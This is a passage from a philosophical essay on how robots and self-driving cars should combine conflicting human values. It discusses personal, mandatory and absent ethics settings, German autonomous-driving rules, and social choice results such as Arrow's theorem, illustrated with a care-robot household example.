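6. So no fixed ethical configuration is appropriate throughout a system's life.

The surveys support the claim that expectations conflict, although people's inconsistent answers make the conflict look larger than it is. The evidence that expectations change is weaker, because a person's answers may vary at random even when their expectations stay the same.

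The second premise is harder to establish. The role experiments suggest that much of the disagreement between passengers and pedestrians comes from their interests. Some disagreement remained when everyone had the same thing to lose, but that could also be because people are uncertain or mistaken about a single basic value. The argument may not need pluralism, however, because Rawls's weaker claim that reasonable people weigh considerations differently would serve nearly as well.

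The third step does not follow from either claim. Ross was a pluralist who thought that particular cases have right answers, and people can sometimes accept a weighting that they would not have chosen. Parity even supports a fixed configuration. If the camera and the floor sensors are on a par, a manufacturer that fits every flat with floor sensors has not chosen a worse option. The care worker or the daughter could still complain about who chose, because the manufacturer decided without asking them.

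The fifth premise is too strong if "everyone" is taken literally. The robot either films the care worker at the bathroom door or it doesn't. If nobody can justify filming to the care worker, and nobody can justify not filming to the daughter, an adaptive robot also fails the test, whatever it does. A weaker standard would require only that everyone could reasonably accept how the decision was made, and some fixed procedures might meet it.

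An argument from moral uncertainty needs fewer assumptions and supports a more modest conclusion. If designers may be wrong about how much privacy matters, they have a reason to make the robot's configuration easy to correct, whether there is one basic value or several. This doesn't show that the robot should change whenever its users' preferences do.

### One rule with different results

The problem with the fourth premise is that a single rule can produce different actions. A consent rule, for example, allows filming a visitor who agrees but not one who refuses. Utilitarians and Kantians each accept one basic principle and still expect people to act differently in different circumstances. Finding that people want a robot to behave differently in a hospital than in a care home therefore doesn't refute a universal rule.

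The rule format that Wen and colleagues use shows how this can work in software:

C ∧ Rel(a, b, role of a, role of b) ⇒ D(action)

C describes the context, Rel states the relationship between a and b, and D marks the action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. One rule forbids a teacher to give a student answers during an exam. A robot with this rule could help the student once the exam is over, without any change to its configuration.

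One reply is that designers cannot list every relevant feature in advance. A rule for the resident and his daughter may omit care workers, for example. A feature can also count differently in a new context. Laitinen and Sahlgren give the example of lying, which is usually bad but can be good in a game of Contraband. A robot that recognises lies but not games would wrongly apply the rule against lying during the game. This is a serious practical problem for any rule written in terms of what sensors can measure. But it shows only that the rule is incomplete, and some universal rule could still be correct. A designer could also add an instruction to ask a person when the situation is unfamiliar.

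A better reply concerns people who disagree about the same situation. The daughter and the care worker may know all the facts about the bathroom door and still want opposite things. Adding context to the rule won't help, because the context is the same for both of them. A rule such as "follow the resident's wishes in his own home" gives different results in different flats, but the care worker rejects it because the flat is her workplace. The defender of a universal rule can answer that she may be wrong, and that her disagreement doesn't refute the rule. This is logically correct, but the defender still has to explain why the rule is right and why the care worker should put up with it.

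The objection therefore shows that varied expectations do not imply a need for varied configurations. But it does not justify fixed behaviour, because a robot that films everyone cannot take consent or danger into account.

### The values in an adaptive procedure

The alternative to a fixed configuration is usually a system that learns what people want and adapts, but somebody still has to choose how it adapts. Laitinen and Sahlgren observe that the design of robots inevitably reflects certain values, at least implicitly. This applies to the part that adapts as much as to the rest.

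Before the robot in the flat can learn anything, its designer must decide whose views it collects, whether a neighbour at the door counts as much as the resident, and what it learns from them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values, and says that AI aligned with one can differ significantly from AI aligned with another. If the resident tells the robot to stop filming but later asks it for a clip of his fall, a robot that follows instructions and one that infers preferences may behave differently the next day. The designer then needs a rule for combining several people's views, and Arrow's theorem shows that no rule based on rankings can meet every condition that seems fair.

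Letting people choose the procedure doesn't remove the problem, because they would need another procedure to make that choice. Someone who rejects fixed configurations only because they have values built in must therefore reject adaptive systems too.

A defender of adaptation can concede this and reply that people may agree more easily on the values in a procedure than on the values in an outcome. Opposing football teams want different decisions from the referee, but both accept that there should be a referee. The daughter and the care worker disagree about the camera, yet both might accept that whoever is undressed decides whether it is on, except after a fall. They would then share a reason to go along with the outcome even while disagreeing about it.

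Parker's medical example of such a procedure comes from Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu, who propose that clinicians who disagree about treating a seriously ill child need not reach consensus. Treatment may go ahead, or stop, if this is lawful and at least one informed clinician on the team would endorse it after proper reflection and take over the child's care. Parker takes this as evidence that people can make reasoned decisions without a master value. The proposal is reasonable evidence that such a procedure is conceivable, but weaker evidence that clinicians who consider a treatment cruel would accept it. The rule also isn't neutral, because it gives one willing clinician more power than a consensus rule would.

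People may also stop accepting a procedure if they always lose. Suppose the resident, his daughter and the care worker vote on each setting, and the resident always sides with his daughter. The care worker has a third of the votes, but hers never changes the outcome. Having an equal vote does little to justify the results to her, particularly if she would lose her job by leaving the flat.

Another reply is that a procedure can include a way to change itself. A constitution has values built in, but citizens can amend it, including its rules for amendment. The starting point will not be neutral, but people can correct a bad one if they have the power to do so. In the flat, the care worker would need a way to challenge the consent rule itself, and someone other than her employer to hear the complaint.

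## One setting for everyone, each user's own setting, or none

Every procedure has values built in, so somebody has to choose them. Writers on self-driving cars have mostly debated three options. A personal ethics setting lets each owner or passenger decide how the car should act when it cannot avoid harming someone. A mandatory setting is a single rule that the state imposes on every car. The third option is to have no ethics setting, so the car has no rule for choosing one person's life over another's.

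### Leaving the choice to the owner

The argument for personal settings begins with responsibility. If a car acts on somebody's moral view in a crash, it seems better for that view to belong to the person riding in it than to a programmer she has never met. One owner may believe she ought to die rather than kill two strangers, and another that he must put his children first. A personal setting lets both follow their conscience.

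*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) turns this idea into a design in which the passenger sets a dial to one of three modes. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. Egoistic mode always saves the passengers, even if other people die as a result. In impartial mode, the car counts everyone equally and minimises deaths. The passenger can change the setting at any time, for instance when a child is on board.

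Their main argument is legal. A driver who kills pedestrians because swerving would have killed her may be able to plead necessity, a defence for people who harm others to escape a serious danger they did not cause. A programmer who wrote the same choice into the car is in no danger, so the defence may not cover him. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any legal system would let him program a car to kill several people to save one. With the dial, the passenger makes the choice, and her own life is at risk. She might escape punishment but still owe compensation, and her insurer would presumably charge more for the egoistic mode. The article cites no court ruling that confirms this analysis, and a judge might think that a passenger who calmly sets the dial before a trip is more like the programmer than the panicking driver.

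Real crashes involve probabilities, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a dial with continuous settings. The passenger gives her own life a weight x and a third party's life a weight 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by that person's chance of dying and takes the course with the lower result. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. The results are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is 70%, the result for staying falls to 0.28 and the car stays on course, although a car that weighted both lives equally would swerve.

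With the dial at x = 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be lawful and want each legal system to limit how selfish a setting can be. The dial also has no effect when the passenger is safe. For example, if the car has to hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, it minimises deaths. So their proposal already contains a common rule, with some room for personal choice within it.

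Respect for conscience is a strong reason to let an owner risk her own life, but a much weaker reason to let her risk a pedestrian's, because the pedestrian also has a conscience and can't choose the setting.

### Why owners might want a common rule

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that a mandatory setting would be better for the owners themselves. They use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for everyone.

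The invented figures below show one owner's risk of dying in traffic, in deaths per 100,000 people a year.

| The owner's car | Everyone else's cars minimise total harm | Everyone else's cars protect their passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises total harm | 2 | 4 |
| Protects its passengers | 1 | 3 |

If everyone else's cars minimise harm, an owner can lower her risk from 2 to 1 by setting hers to protect her. If everyone else's cars protect their passengers, she can lower it from 4 to 3 in the same way. Self-protection is therefore her best choice whatever the others do. The same is true of every other owner, so they all choose self-protection and face a risk of 3, when they would have faced 2 if all their cars minimised harm.

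As Bracanović explains the argument in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, even owners who start with a self-sacrificing setting will notice that selfish owners are taking advantage of them, and will eventually switch to a selfish one. Gogoll and Müller's solution is for the government to impose an industry standard that minimises harm to everyone affected. An owner can sensibly support this standard even though she would break it if she could, which fits Bonnefon's finding that people want other people's cars to minimise deaths but would rather buy one that protects them.

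In Gogoll and Müller's example, which Pan (2022) summarises in the slides *Autonomous cars*, one car carries two people, another carries one, and only one car can be saved. A mandatory rule always saves the pair, so one person dies. If the cars instead protect their own passengers and each is equally likely to be lost, an average of 1.5 people die. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three people has a 1 in 3 risk of dying under the rule and a 1 in 2 risk without it.

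A mandatory rule could still lead to more deaths if it discouraged people from buying the cars. Suppose that people who keep driving themselves face a risk of 8. If personal settings persuaded everyone to switch, the average risk would be 3. If a share s of people refused to buy cars under the mandatory rule, the average would be 2(1 − s) + 8s, or 2 + 6s. This exceeds 3 if more than a sixth of people refuse, even without counting the danger that human drivers pose to others. Nobody knows what the real share would be.

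The insurance premium that Contissa and colleagues mention offers another way out of the dilemma. Suppose an owner who chooses self-protection has to pay an extra premium that bothers her as much as 1.5 units of risk. When others minimise harm, her total burden is then 2.5 if she protects herself and 2 if she minimises harm too. When they don't, the totals are 4.5 and 4. Minimising harm becomes her best choice in both cases, without the state forbidding anything. However, rich owners might pay the premium and go on endangering pedestrians.

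### Which common rule

Supporters of a mandatory setting also have to decide what it should be. Contissa and colleagues describe a car that can either stay on course, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. Staying on course would cause an expected 0.9 deaths and swerving 1.8, so a car that minimises expected deaths would stay on course. The philosopher Derek Leben has proposed a different rule, based on Rawls's work, under which the car makes the worst-off person's prospects as good as possible. That car would swerve, because the worst-off person would then face a 60% risk of death instead of a 90% risk.

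Contissa and colleagues find this counterintuitive. Someone who didn't know which of the four people she was would face a 22.5% risk if the car stayed on course and a 45% risk if it swerved. The lower risk is a good reason to prefer minimising deaths, but only for people who really could have been any of the four.

Minimising harm crash by crash can also be unfair. In a chapter of *Autonomes Fahren*, Patrick Lin describes a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. To minimise harm, the car would hit the one with the helmet because he is more likely to survive. This would penalise him for being careful, and other riders might stop wearing helmets. A rule-maker would have to count the resulting deaths as well, which makes "minimise harm" harder to program than it sounds.

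### Cars without an ethics setting

Bracanović thinks that both kinds of setting do serious moral damage. Personal settings would mostly be selfish and would treat other people merely as means. Mandatory settings would also sacrifice people without their consent, and the state would take away the individual's moral choice when lives are at stake. He concedes that a mandatory setting would save the most lives, and he ranks cars without settings second. He considers the extra deaths acceptable because cars without settings would avoid the moral damage.

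The charge of treating people merely as means is too broad. If a car stays on course and kills a pedestrian, its passenger gains nothing from the pedestrian's presence, because the passenger would have been just as safe on an empty road. The case is more like Switch than Footbridge, where the man's body stops the vehicle. The pedestrian may have a serious complaint about how little her life counted, but that is different from a complaint about being used as a means.

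Bracanović also argues that people who care only about consequences should reject mandatory settings. He compares such settings to the "survival lottery", a thought experiment by John Harris in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs, saving two or more patients each time. But the lottery would terrify everyone. Under a mandatory setting, he says, a person would likewise die only because she happened to cross a street when others outnumbered her.

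The comparison is fairly good when a car swerves into somebody who was safe on the pavement, but weaker when the car sacrifices its passenger, who chose to ride in the machine that creates the danger. Bracanović doesn't claim to have shown that people would be afraid. A rule that cut everyone's risk of dying might reassure them instead, but he replies that defenders of the lottery could say the same.

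Héder, a researcher in Hungary, proposes that a car without an ethics setting should brake hard and never swerve. This behavior is easy to program and to predict. Nobody could make such a car kill its passengers by jumping in front of it, and the car would not swerve into a pedestrian who leaps aside. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, also wants braking to be the default, because swerving adds risks that the car's software cannot reliably estimate. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral student.

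However, if every car has to brake and stay in its lane, that rule is itself a mandatory setting. It affects who dies even though it doesn't compare lives. Héder himself calls the rule "self-preserving", because it never sends the passengers into a wall to spare someone in the road. A pedestrian might reasonably object that this is an ethics setting.

The stakes depend on how often cars would face such a choice. Bracanović assumes for the sake of argument that cars without settings would prevent 80% of road deaths and that settings would prevent the other 20%. The 20% figure is probably far too high, because few fatal crashes involve a choice of victims. If the true figure is a fraction of 1%, his position would lead to few additional deaths, but the mandatory setting would also do much less damage than he fears, because it would hardly ever sacrifice anyone.

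A car could also choose at random between saving its passenger and saving a larger group. *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (Bodenschatz, 2025) suggests that this might be a compromise between what society accepts and buyers' wish for some protection. *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz) reports three studies with 935 participants, in which many people in Germany and the United States preferred to randomise. The car's behaviour would vary even though the procedure was fixed, and somebody would still have to set the odds.

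### When owners are seldom bystanders

In the prisoner's dilemma, owners have a selfish reason to accept a common rule, because other people's cars endanger them. This reason is weaker if owners and bystanders are different people. Gogoll and Müller leave open whether harm to pedestrians counts or only harm to people in vehicles. Héder thinks road users can reach a compromise fairly easily, since the same person may walk in the morning, cycle during the day and take a driverless taxi in the evening. That seems right for many city dwellers, but he gives no data, and some pedestrians will never be able to afford a ride.

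The daughter and the care worker in the older man's flat rarely swap roles. Suppose every household with a monitoring robot can either film freely or follow a common rule that restricts filming. The invented figures below show the burden on each person. The household's burden is mainly slower help after a fall, and the care worker's is lost privacy and the fear of losing her job.

| Rule for all robots | Burden on the daughter's household | Burden on a full-time care worker |
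|---|---|---|
| Film freely | 1 | 6 |
| Restrict filming | 2 | 2 |

If the daughter also worked full time as a carer in other people's homes, she would bear a carer's burden as well as her own. Her total burden would be 1 + 6 = 7 with unrestricted filming and 2 + 2 = 4 with the restriction, so the restriction would leave her better off. But she works in an office, so the restriction raises her burden from 1 to 2.

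More generally, suppose she spends a fraction q of the hours that a care worker does in front of other people's robots. She loses 1 + 6q under free filming and 2 + 2q under the restriction, so the restriction benefits her only if q is more than a quarter. For someone who visits a friend with a robot twice a year, q is almost zero.

This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because other households' settings barely affect the daughter and she gains nothing when they restrict their robots too. Anyone who wants her to accept the rule has to appeal to the care worker's claims. They might argue that nobody should have to give up her privacy to earn a wage, or that it is unfair to impose a burden of 6 on one person to spare another a burden of 1. Someone who didn't know which woman she would be would probably choose the restriction, since it has an average burden of 2 instead of 3.5. But the daughter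 does know, so this argument appeals to fairness and gives her no selfish reason to agree.

The two women could also bargain. The restriction reduces the care worker's burden by 4 and adds 1 to the household's. If they could measure these burdens in money, the care worker could pay the household any sum between the two amounts to stop filming, and both would be better off. But this bargain assumes that the household was entitled to film her, which she disputes. Robots that negotiate a setting among the people present also need a starting point, and whoever benefits from it has less reason to compromise.

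### The German rules

In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission opposed both judging people by personal features and sacrificing people who are not involved in creating the risk. According to Bracanović, it also rejected sacrificing one person to save several, and thought it would be paternalistic for the state to prescribe the "correct" choice in such cases.

The commission was less opposed to a common rule than this suggests. It accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, and reasoned that such a program could be in everyone's interest before any accident happens if it reduced every road user's risk equally. This reasoning works only when people face similar risks, as in Gogoll and Müller's example. The rule about people who are not involved doesn't require similar risks. It protects a woman on the pavement even if she never rides in a car, so it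 is the better model for protecting the care worker.

The commission's report became the basis for the Autonomous Driving Act, which came into force in July 2021. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, describes the Act as the world's first attempt at comprehensive regulation of self-driving cars on public roads. The Act requires these cars to have an accident-avoidance system, and Hölzer lists three requirements for that system. It must aim to avoid and reduce harm. If it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering human lives, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

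This setting is mandatory but incomplete. The three requirements include the commission's rule on personal features but not its rule on people who are not involved, and they don't specify whether a car should save the larger group. They don't mention an egoistic dial either, though one would be hard to reconcile with the duty to reduce harm. Kirchmair criticises the Act for not regulating moral dilemmas comprehensively. He thinks the law should decide them, not companies or individuals, and that the state's duty to protect life may even justify weighing lives against each other.

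A decree on approving and operating the cars followed in June 2022, and the government revised it in July 2023. In December 2025, Hölzer still described the same three requirements. He also points to a United Nations regulation, R157, on systems that keep a car in its lane while a human remains ready to take over. Under R157, a car may swerve to avoid a collision only if swerving is at least as safe as braking, both for its occupants and for everyone else. When it swerves, it must not hit another road user or force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard. In practice, this regulation is closer to Héder's proposal than to a rule of hitting the smaller group of people.

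### Where the payoffs come from

Game theory can show what follows from a set of payoffs, but it can't supply the payoffs. If a lone self-protector in the first table faced a risk of 2.5 instead of 1, an owner would do best to minimise harm as long as everyone else did, and to protect herself if everyone else protected themselves. Both arrangements would be stable, so the state might only have to persuade enough owners to start minimising harm, without forcing them to continue.

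The evidence about what owners would choose is mixed. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% of people said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. In Frank's first role experiment, by contrast, most people in the passenger role chose to die for a single pedestrian. If many owners are that reluctant to save themselves at a pedestrian's expense, guilt, like the insurance premium, could make self-protection less attractive. The payoffs also depend on what the cars can do. Hölzer says current systems cannot reliably detect age, gender or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. A car that often miscounts would save fewer lives when trying to minimise deaths, so the difference between 2 and 3 in the table might nearly disappear.

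For the flat, researchers could estimate q by asking robot owners how often other people's robots film them. The burden of 6 is harder to establish, because it puts the care worker's privacy and the household's safety on one scale. If the two values are incommensurable, nobody can add up the burdens and conclude that the restriction is better overall. The daughter would still prefer free filming and the care worker would still prefer the restriction, since each woman only has to compare her own two outcomes.

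## What voting and welfare theory show about combining values

Suppose the people in the older man's flat have to choose between video, a fall sensor without a camera, and no sensing. They can still rank these options and vote, even if nobody can measure privacy and safety on one scale.

In this example, the resident wants no sensing, but would rather have the sensor than video. His daughter prefers the sensor because it wouldn't film her father, though she would accept video rather than leave him with nothing. The care worker wants video because footage would protect her if somebody falsely accused her of hurting him. She ranks the sensor last because it would report a fall during her visit without showing that she hadn't caused it.

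| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | No sensing | Sensor | Video |
| Daughter | Sensor | Video | No sensing |
| Care worker | Video | No sensing | Sensor |

The resident and the care worker prefer no sensing to the sensor. The resident and his daughter prefer the sensor to video. But the daughter and the care worker prefer video to no sensing, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever option the household picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

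Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. If the daughter puts video against no sensing first, video wins but then loses to the sensor, her favourite. If the resident puts the sensor against video first, the sensor wins but then loses to no sensing, his favourite.

Cycles may be fairly rare. If three people were each equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three options, 12 of the 216 combinations would produce a cycle, or about 6%. But a manufacturer that sells a million robots would still encounter many cycles.

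### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. His theorem founded modern social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions. It covers every rule that turns the rankings of two or more people into one group ranking of at least three options. No such rule can meet all five of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | An escape that gives it up |
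|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people hold | Use the rule only where people's rankings fit a common pattern |
| Consistency | The group ranks every pair of options, and if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Leave some pairs unranked |
| Unanimity | If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B | Let the manufacturer fix one ranking for all households |
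| Independence | The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A and B | Give points for each place in a ranking |
| No dictator | Nobody's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want | Let the householder decide |

The proof shows how power ends up with one person. Suppose a rule meets the first four conditions, and the resident and the care worker always get their way when they agree. In the flat, both prefer no sensing to the sensor, so the group must rank no sensing above the sensor. If the group also ranks no sensing above video, the resident has prevailed alone, because the other two prefer video. Otherwise the group ranks video at least as high as no sensing, and therefore above the sensor, so the care worker has prevailed alone, because the other two prefer the sensor to video. Either way, one person has overridden the other two on one pair. By independence,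 that person will do so whenever the three divide over that pair in the same way.

This power then extends to other pairs of options. Suppose the resident can impose his preference for no sensing over video. He ranks no sensing first, video second and the sensor last, while the two women rank video above both other options. Everyone prefers video to the sensor, so unanimity puts video above the sensor in the group ranking. Consistency then puts no sensing above the sensor, whichever of those two the women prefer. By independence, this result cannot depend on where anyone placed video, so the resident can also impose no sensing over the sensor. Similar steps give him power over every other pair. The full proof begins with all three people, who get their way by unanimity, and uses the same reasoning to shrink the group that can override the rest.

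The theorem shows that no rule meets the conditions for every possible set of rankings, but a rule may still work well in most households. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2018) uses impossibility results to argue that a highly capable AI system should not have a utility function, which scores every outcome on a single scale. Whether such a result matters for a particular robot depends on which condition its designer can give up.

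Giving up unrestricted domain does little harm for some settings, such as how long the robot waits before it sends an alert. If the daughter wants thirty seconds, the care worker two minutes and the resident ten, and each likes a delay less the further it is from their favourite, two minutes beats every other delay in a majority vote. The cycle in the flat arises because the care worker ranks the sensor below both the more intrusive option and the less intrusive one.

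Leaving pairs of options unranked is less useful. A cautious rule might rank one option above another only when everyone agrees, but the three people in the flat don't agree about any pair, and the robot still has to do something. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that when values are incommensurable, a system that declines to rank the options must still choose by hidden weights, by an arbitrary tie-break or by asking a human each time. The paper objects that asking does not scale. That is a serious problem for software that moderates millions of posts, but a much smaller one for a robot that needs an answer once a month.

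A manufacturer that fixes one ranking for every household avoids cycles and makes nobody in the flat a dictator. But its robot would keep filming even if the resident, the daughter and the care worker all wanted it to stop, which is a precise version of the complaint against fixed behaviour.

The most familiar way to give up independence is to award points. Under the Borda count, each person gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last. All three options in the flat then tie with three points. If the care worker decides that the sensor is better than nothing, video moves ahead of no sensing by three points to two, although nobody has changed how they rank those two options against each other. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, cite a finding that training on pooled human preferences implicitly follows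 a Borda rule, so developers of AI assistants may use something close to this rule without choosing it.

Letting software represent people does not remove the difficulty either. Forster, Muellner and colleagues (2026) adapt social choice theory to groups of language-model agents that each represent a stakeholder. Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, treat fairness as emerging when agents work together, but present this as a way of working within Arrow's limit, not as a refutation. Deliberation could help if it changed the rankings, for example by persuading the care worker that the sensor is harmless.

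### Private matters

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that letting each person decide private matters alone, which might avoid some of these votes, can conflict with unanimity. His proof doesn't need Arrow's independence condition.

*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) retells Sen's example. There is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even more if Prude had to.

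If Prude has the final say between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, then nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. If Lewd has the same say about himself, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. So Lewd should get the book, yet both men would rather Prude read it. Respecting each man's choice about his own reading leads to a result that both consider worse than an available alternative.

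The clash arises because each man cares what the other reads. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) uses a narrower condition called Liberalism, under which society defers to a person only when everyone else is indifferent between the options. Sen's example of a man choosing what colour to paint his bathroom fits this condition, since presumably nobody else minds the colour. The paper proves that the condition is compatible with respecting unanimous preferences.

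This protects very little in the flat. The narrow condition doesn't apply to the care worker's objection to being filmed at the bathroom door, because the outcome also matters to the daughter, who fears that her father will lie there unseen. Sen's broader version would give the care worker a say, but only after somebody had decided that filming her at work is her private matter and not the householder's, and neither theorem provides a way to decide that.

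The daughter's worry also differs morally from Prude's disapproval. A designer might reasonably ignore a neighbour who dislikes the thought of robots in other people's homes, but not one whom the robot records. To tell these objections apart, the robot would need information about people's reasons as well as their rankings.

### Adding up strengths of preference

Rankings omit how much people care. Suppose each person scores the options from 0 to 10:

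| Person | No sensing | Sensor | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Daughter | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Care worker | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 17 |

The scores can be defined exactly, so that the resident's 6 for the sensor means he would be equally happy with the sensor for certain or a gamble with a 60% chance of no sensing and a 40% chance of video. Because the totals are numbers, ranking the options by them cannot produce a cycle, and video ranks first.

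The economist John Harsanyi gave a powerful argument for adding in 1955. He assumed that each person chooses consistently between gambles, that society does too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. He proved that society's score for an option must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' scores:

U = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ + β

Here u₁ is the first person's score for the option, α₁ is that person's weight, and β is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* derives a sum of the same form for people whose preferences allow for doubt about the probabilities.

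But the theorem doesn't supply the weights, and in the flat the result depends on them. With equal weights, video wins. If the resident's scores count double, the totals are 24 for no sensing, 22 for the sensor and 17 for video, so no sensing wins. If the daughter's count double, the totals are 14, 26 and 24, and the sensor wins. We can't find the right weights by watching what people choose, because the resident would make the same choices if all his scores were twice as large.

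Giving everyone the same range from 0 to 10 assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally to each of them, so it is less neutral than it looks. This assumption is doubtful if the care worker might lose her job and the daughter would only worry more. Somebody has to compare the two women's lives, perhaps by imagining being each of them in turn, and people who try this may reach different answers. But most people would agree that losing a job is worse than a few anxious evenings, even if they couldn't say how many times worse.

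Harsanyi's assumption about society is also disputed. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that giving a benefit outright to one of two equally deserving people and tossing a coin to decide who gets it have the same weighted sum. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. If they are right, a society can have good reason to violate Harsanyi's conditions.

### Why people may misreport

People can also exaggerate how strong their preferences are. With the scores above, the resident gets video, his worst option. If he claims that the sensor is worth 10 to him instead of 6, its total rises to 20 and he gets the sensor.

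Ranking the options doesn't prevent this. Suppose the household votes first between no sensing and the sensor, then between the winner and video. If everyone votes honestly, no sensing wins the first vote but loses the second, so the resident again gets video. If he votes for the sensor in the first round instead, the sensor wins both votes.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that if a voting rule leaves nothing to chance and at least three options can win, then either one person dictates the result or somebody can sometimes do better by misreporting their preferences. Gibbard's version also covers procedures that ask for scores or other input instead of rankings.

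The resident can gain by lying only if he can guess how the others will vote. Strangers who use the same pavement robot can rarely do that, but a father knows his daughter's views quite well. He could also mislead a robot that infers preferences from behaviour, by acting upset whenever the camera turned towards him.

People may also stay silent because honesty would hurt them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes a participation condition, under which nobody should get a worse outcome by stating their preferences than by withholding them. The paper notes that this is not guaranteed, since a system could use what people tell it to pursue its own main objective. If the care worker tells the robot that she dislikes the camera and the daughter can read the log, the robot fails the condition even if it counts every vote correctly.

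The household could draw one person's name at random and follow that person's first choice, so that nobody gains by lying about their favourite. But the draw may impose an option that the other two hate, and its fairness depends on who is included.

### Who has a vote

All of these theorems begin with a list of people. None of them determines who should be on it.

In the flat, the choice of who votes can decide the outcome. Suppose two neighbours who sometimes stop at the door share the resident's ranking. If they vote too, no sensing beats the sensor by four votes to one and video by three to two. Their votes end the cycle and switch off the fall detection, though they spend only a few minutes a week near the robot.

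*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* points out that anonymity, a standard condition that makes a rule treat all voters alike, would forbid the obvious remedy of giving more weight to people whom the robot affects more. It also observes that a system can satisfy anonymity by ignoring everybody, so anonymity does not guarantee anyone influence.

Weighting votes unequally requires a measure of how much each person is affected, and simple measures work badly. If votes were proportional to hours spent near the robot, the resident might have 120, the care worker 10 and the daughter 3. The resident would then hold about 90% of the votes and be a dictator in Arrow's sense. The measure would also leave out the risk of the care worker losing her job over one clip.

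Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* distinguishes an AI system's direct goals, which are those of its operator, from social goals, which also take account of the other people it affects. A robot that does exactly what its resident wants may meet the direct goals but fail the social ones. The distinction makes it easier to see that leaving out bystanders' values is a decision, but it doesn't determine how many votes a bystander such as a courier should have.

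Hodel and Kotut (2025), in *AI Has No Rights*, propose that operators state each system's purpose and obtain informed approval from stakeholders before it affects them. Users and indirect stakeholders could report a system they hadn't approved. Prior approval seems workable for the care worker, whom the daughter can ask before the first visit. It is much harder to get for a pavement robot, whose operator doesn't know who will walk past. Reporting is more promising there, as long as the person who complains doesn't depend on the operator for a living.

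### Voting on whom a car should save

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) tried to turn these ideas into software for driverless cars. They used the answers of 1.3 million people on the Moral Machine website to estimate how much weight each person gave to features such as the victims' ages. They then averaged these weights into one model of the population. In a new dilemma, the car would use this model to predict how people would rank the options, then apply a voting rule to pick one.

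Modeling each person's preferences as a weighted sum of features makes it possible to vote on dilemmas that nobody has ever seen. It also escapes Arrow's theorem by restricting the preferences people can have. Someone who thinks that a car must never compare victims doesn't fit easily into such a model.

Averaging can also give minorities too little influence, a danger that *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raises in its title. In an invented example, a third of voters care only about the number of lives and two thirds care only about age. The averaged model gives lives a weight of 1/3 and age 2/3. When the two groups disagree, the minority prevails only if the difference in lives is more than twice the difference in age, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. If the differences are spread evenly over that scale, the minority prevails in a quarter of the disputes, less than its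 one-third share of the voters.

Critics mainly objected to inferring what a car should do from what people choose. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) cites Awad as saying that the website's purpose was purely descriptive. Yet he and two of his survey colleagues also helped write the voting proposal, which recommended aggregating people's opinions "in the absence of such ground-truth principles". The 2022 paper dates the proposal to a month after the survey's results appeared in 2018, but the proposal had circulated since 2017, so the descriptive and prescriptive aims coexisted.

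*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that leaving race and ethnicity out of the dilemmas was itself an ethical choice, and that the resulting values are therefore "neither culturally accurate nor ethically grounded". The paper also considers the defence that the system maximises utility. This defence mistakes the weights, which describe how visitors chose between victims, for measures of how much well-being anyone would gain or lose. Unlike some of their readers, Noothigattu and colleagues did not claim that the system's decisions were ethical.

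The system's age weights would also be hard to use in Germany, where the law forbids automated cars from weighing lives by personal characteristics. Designers cannot use a vote to determine which questions the voters are entitled to decide.

### The claim that one system cannot be fair to everyone

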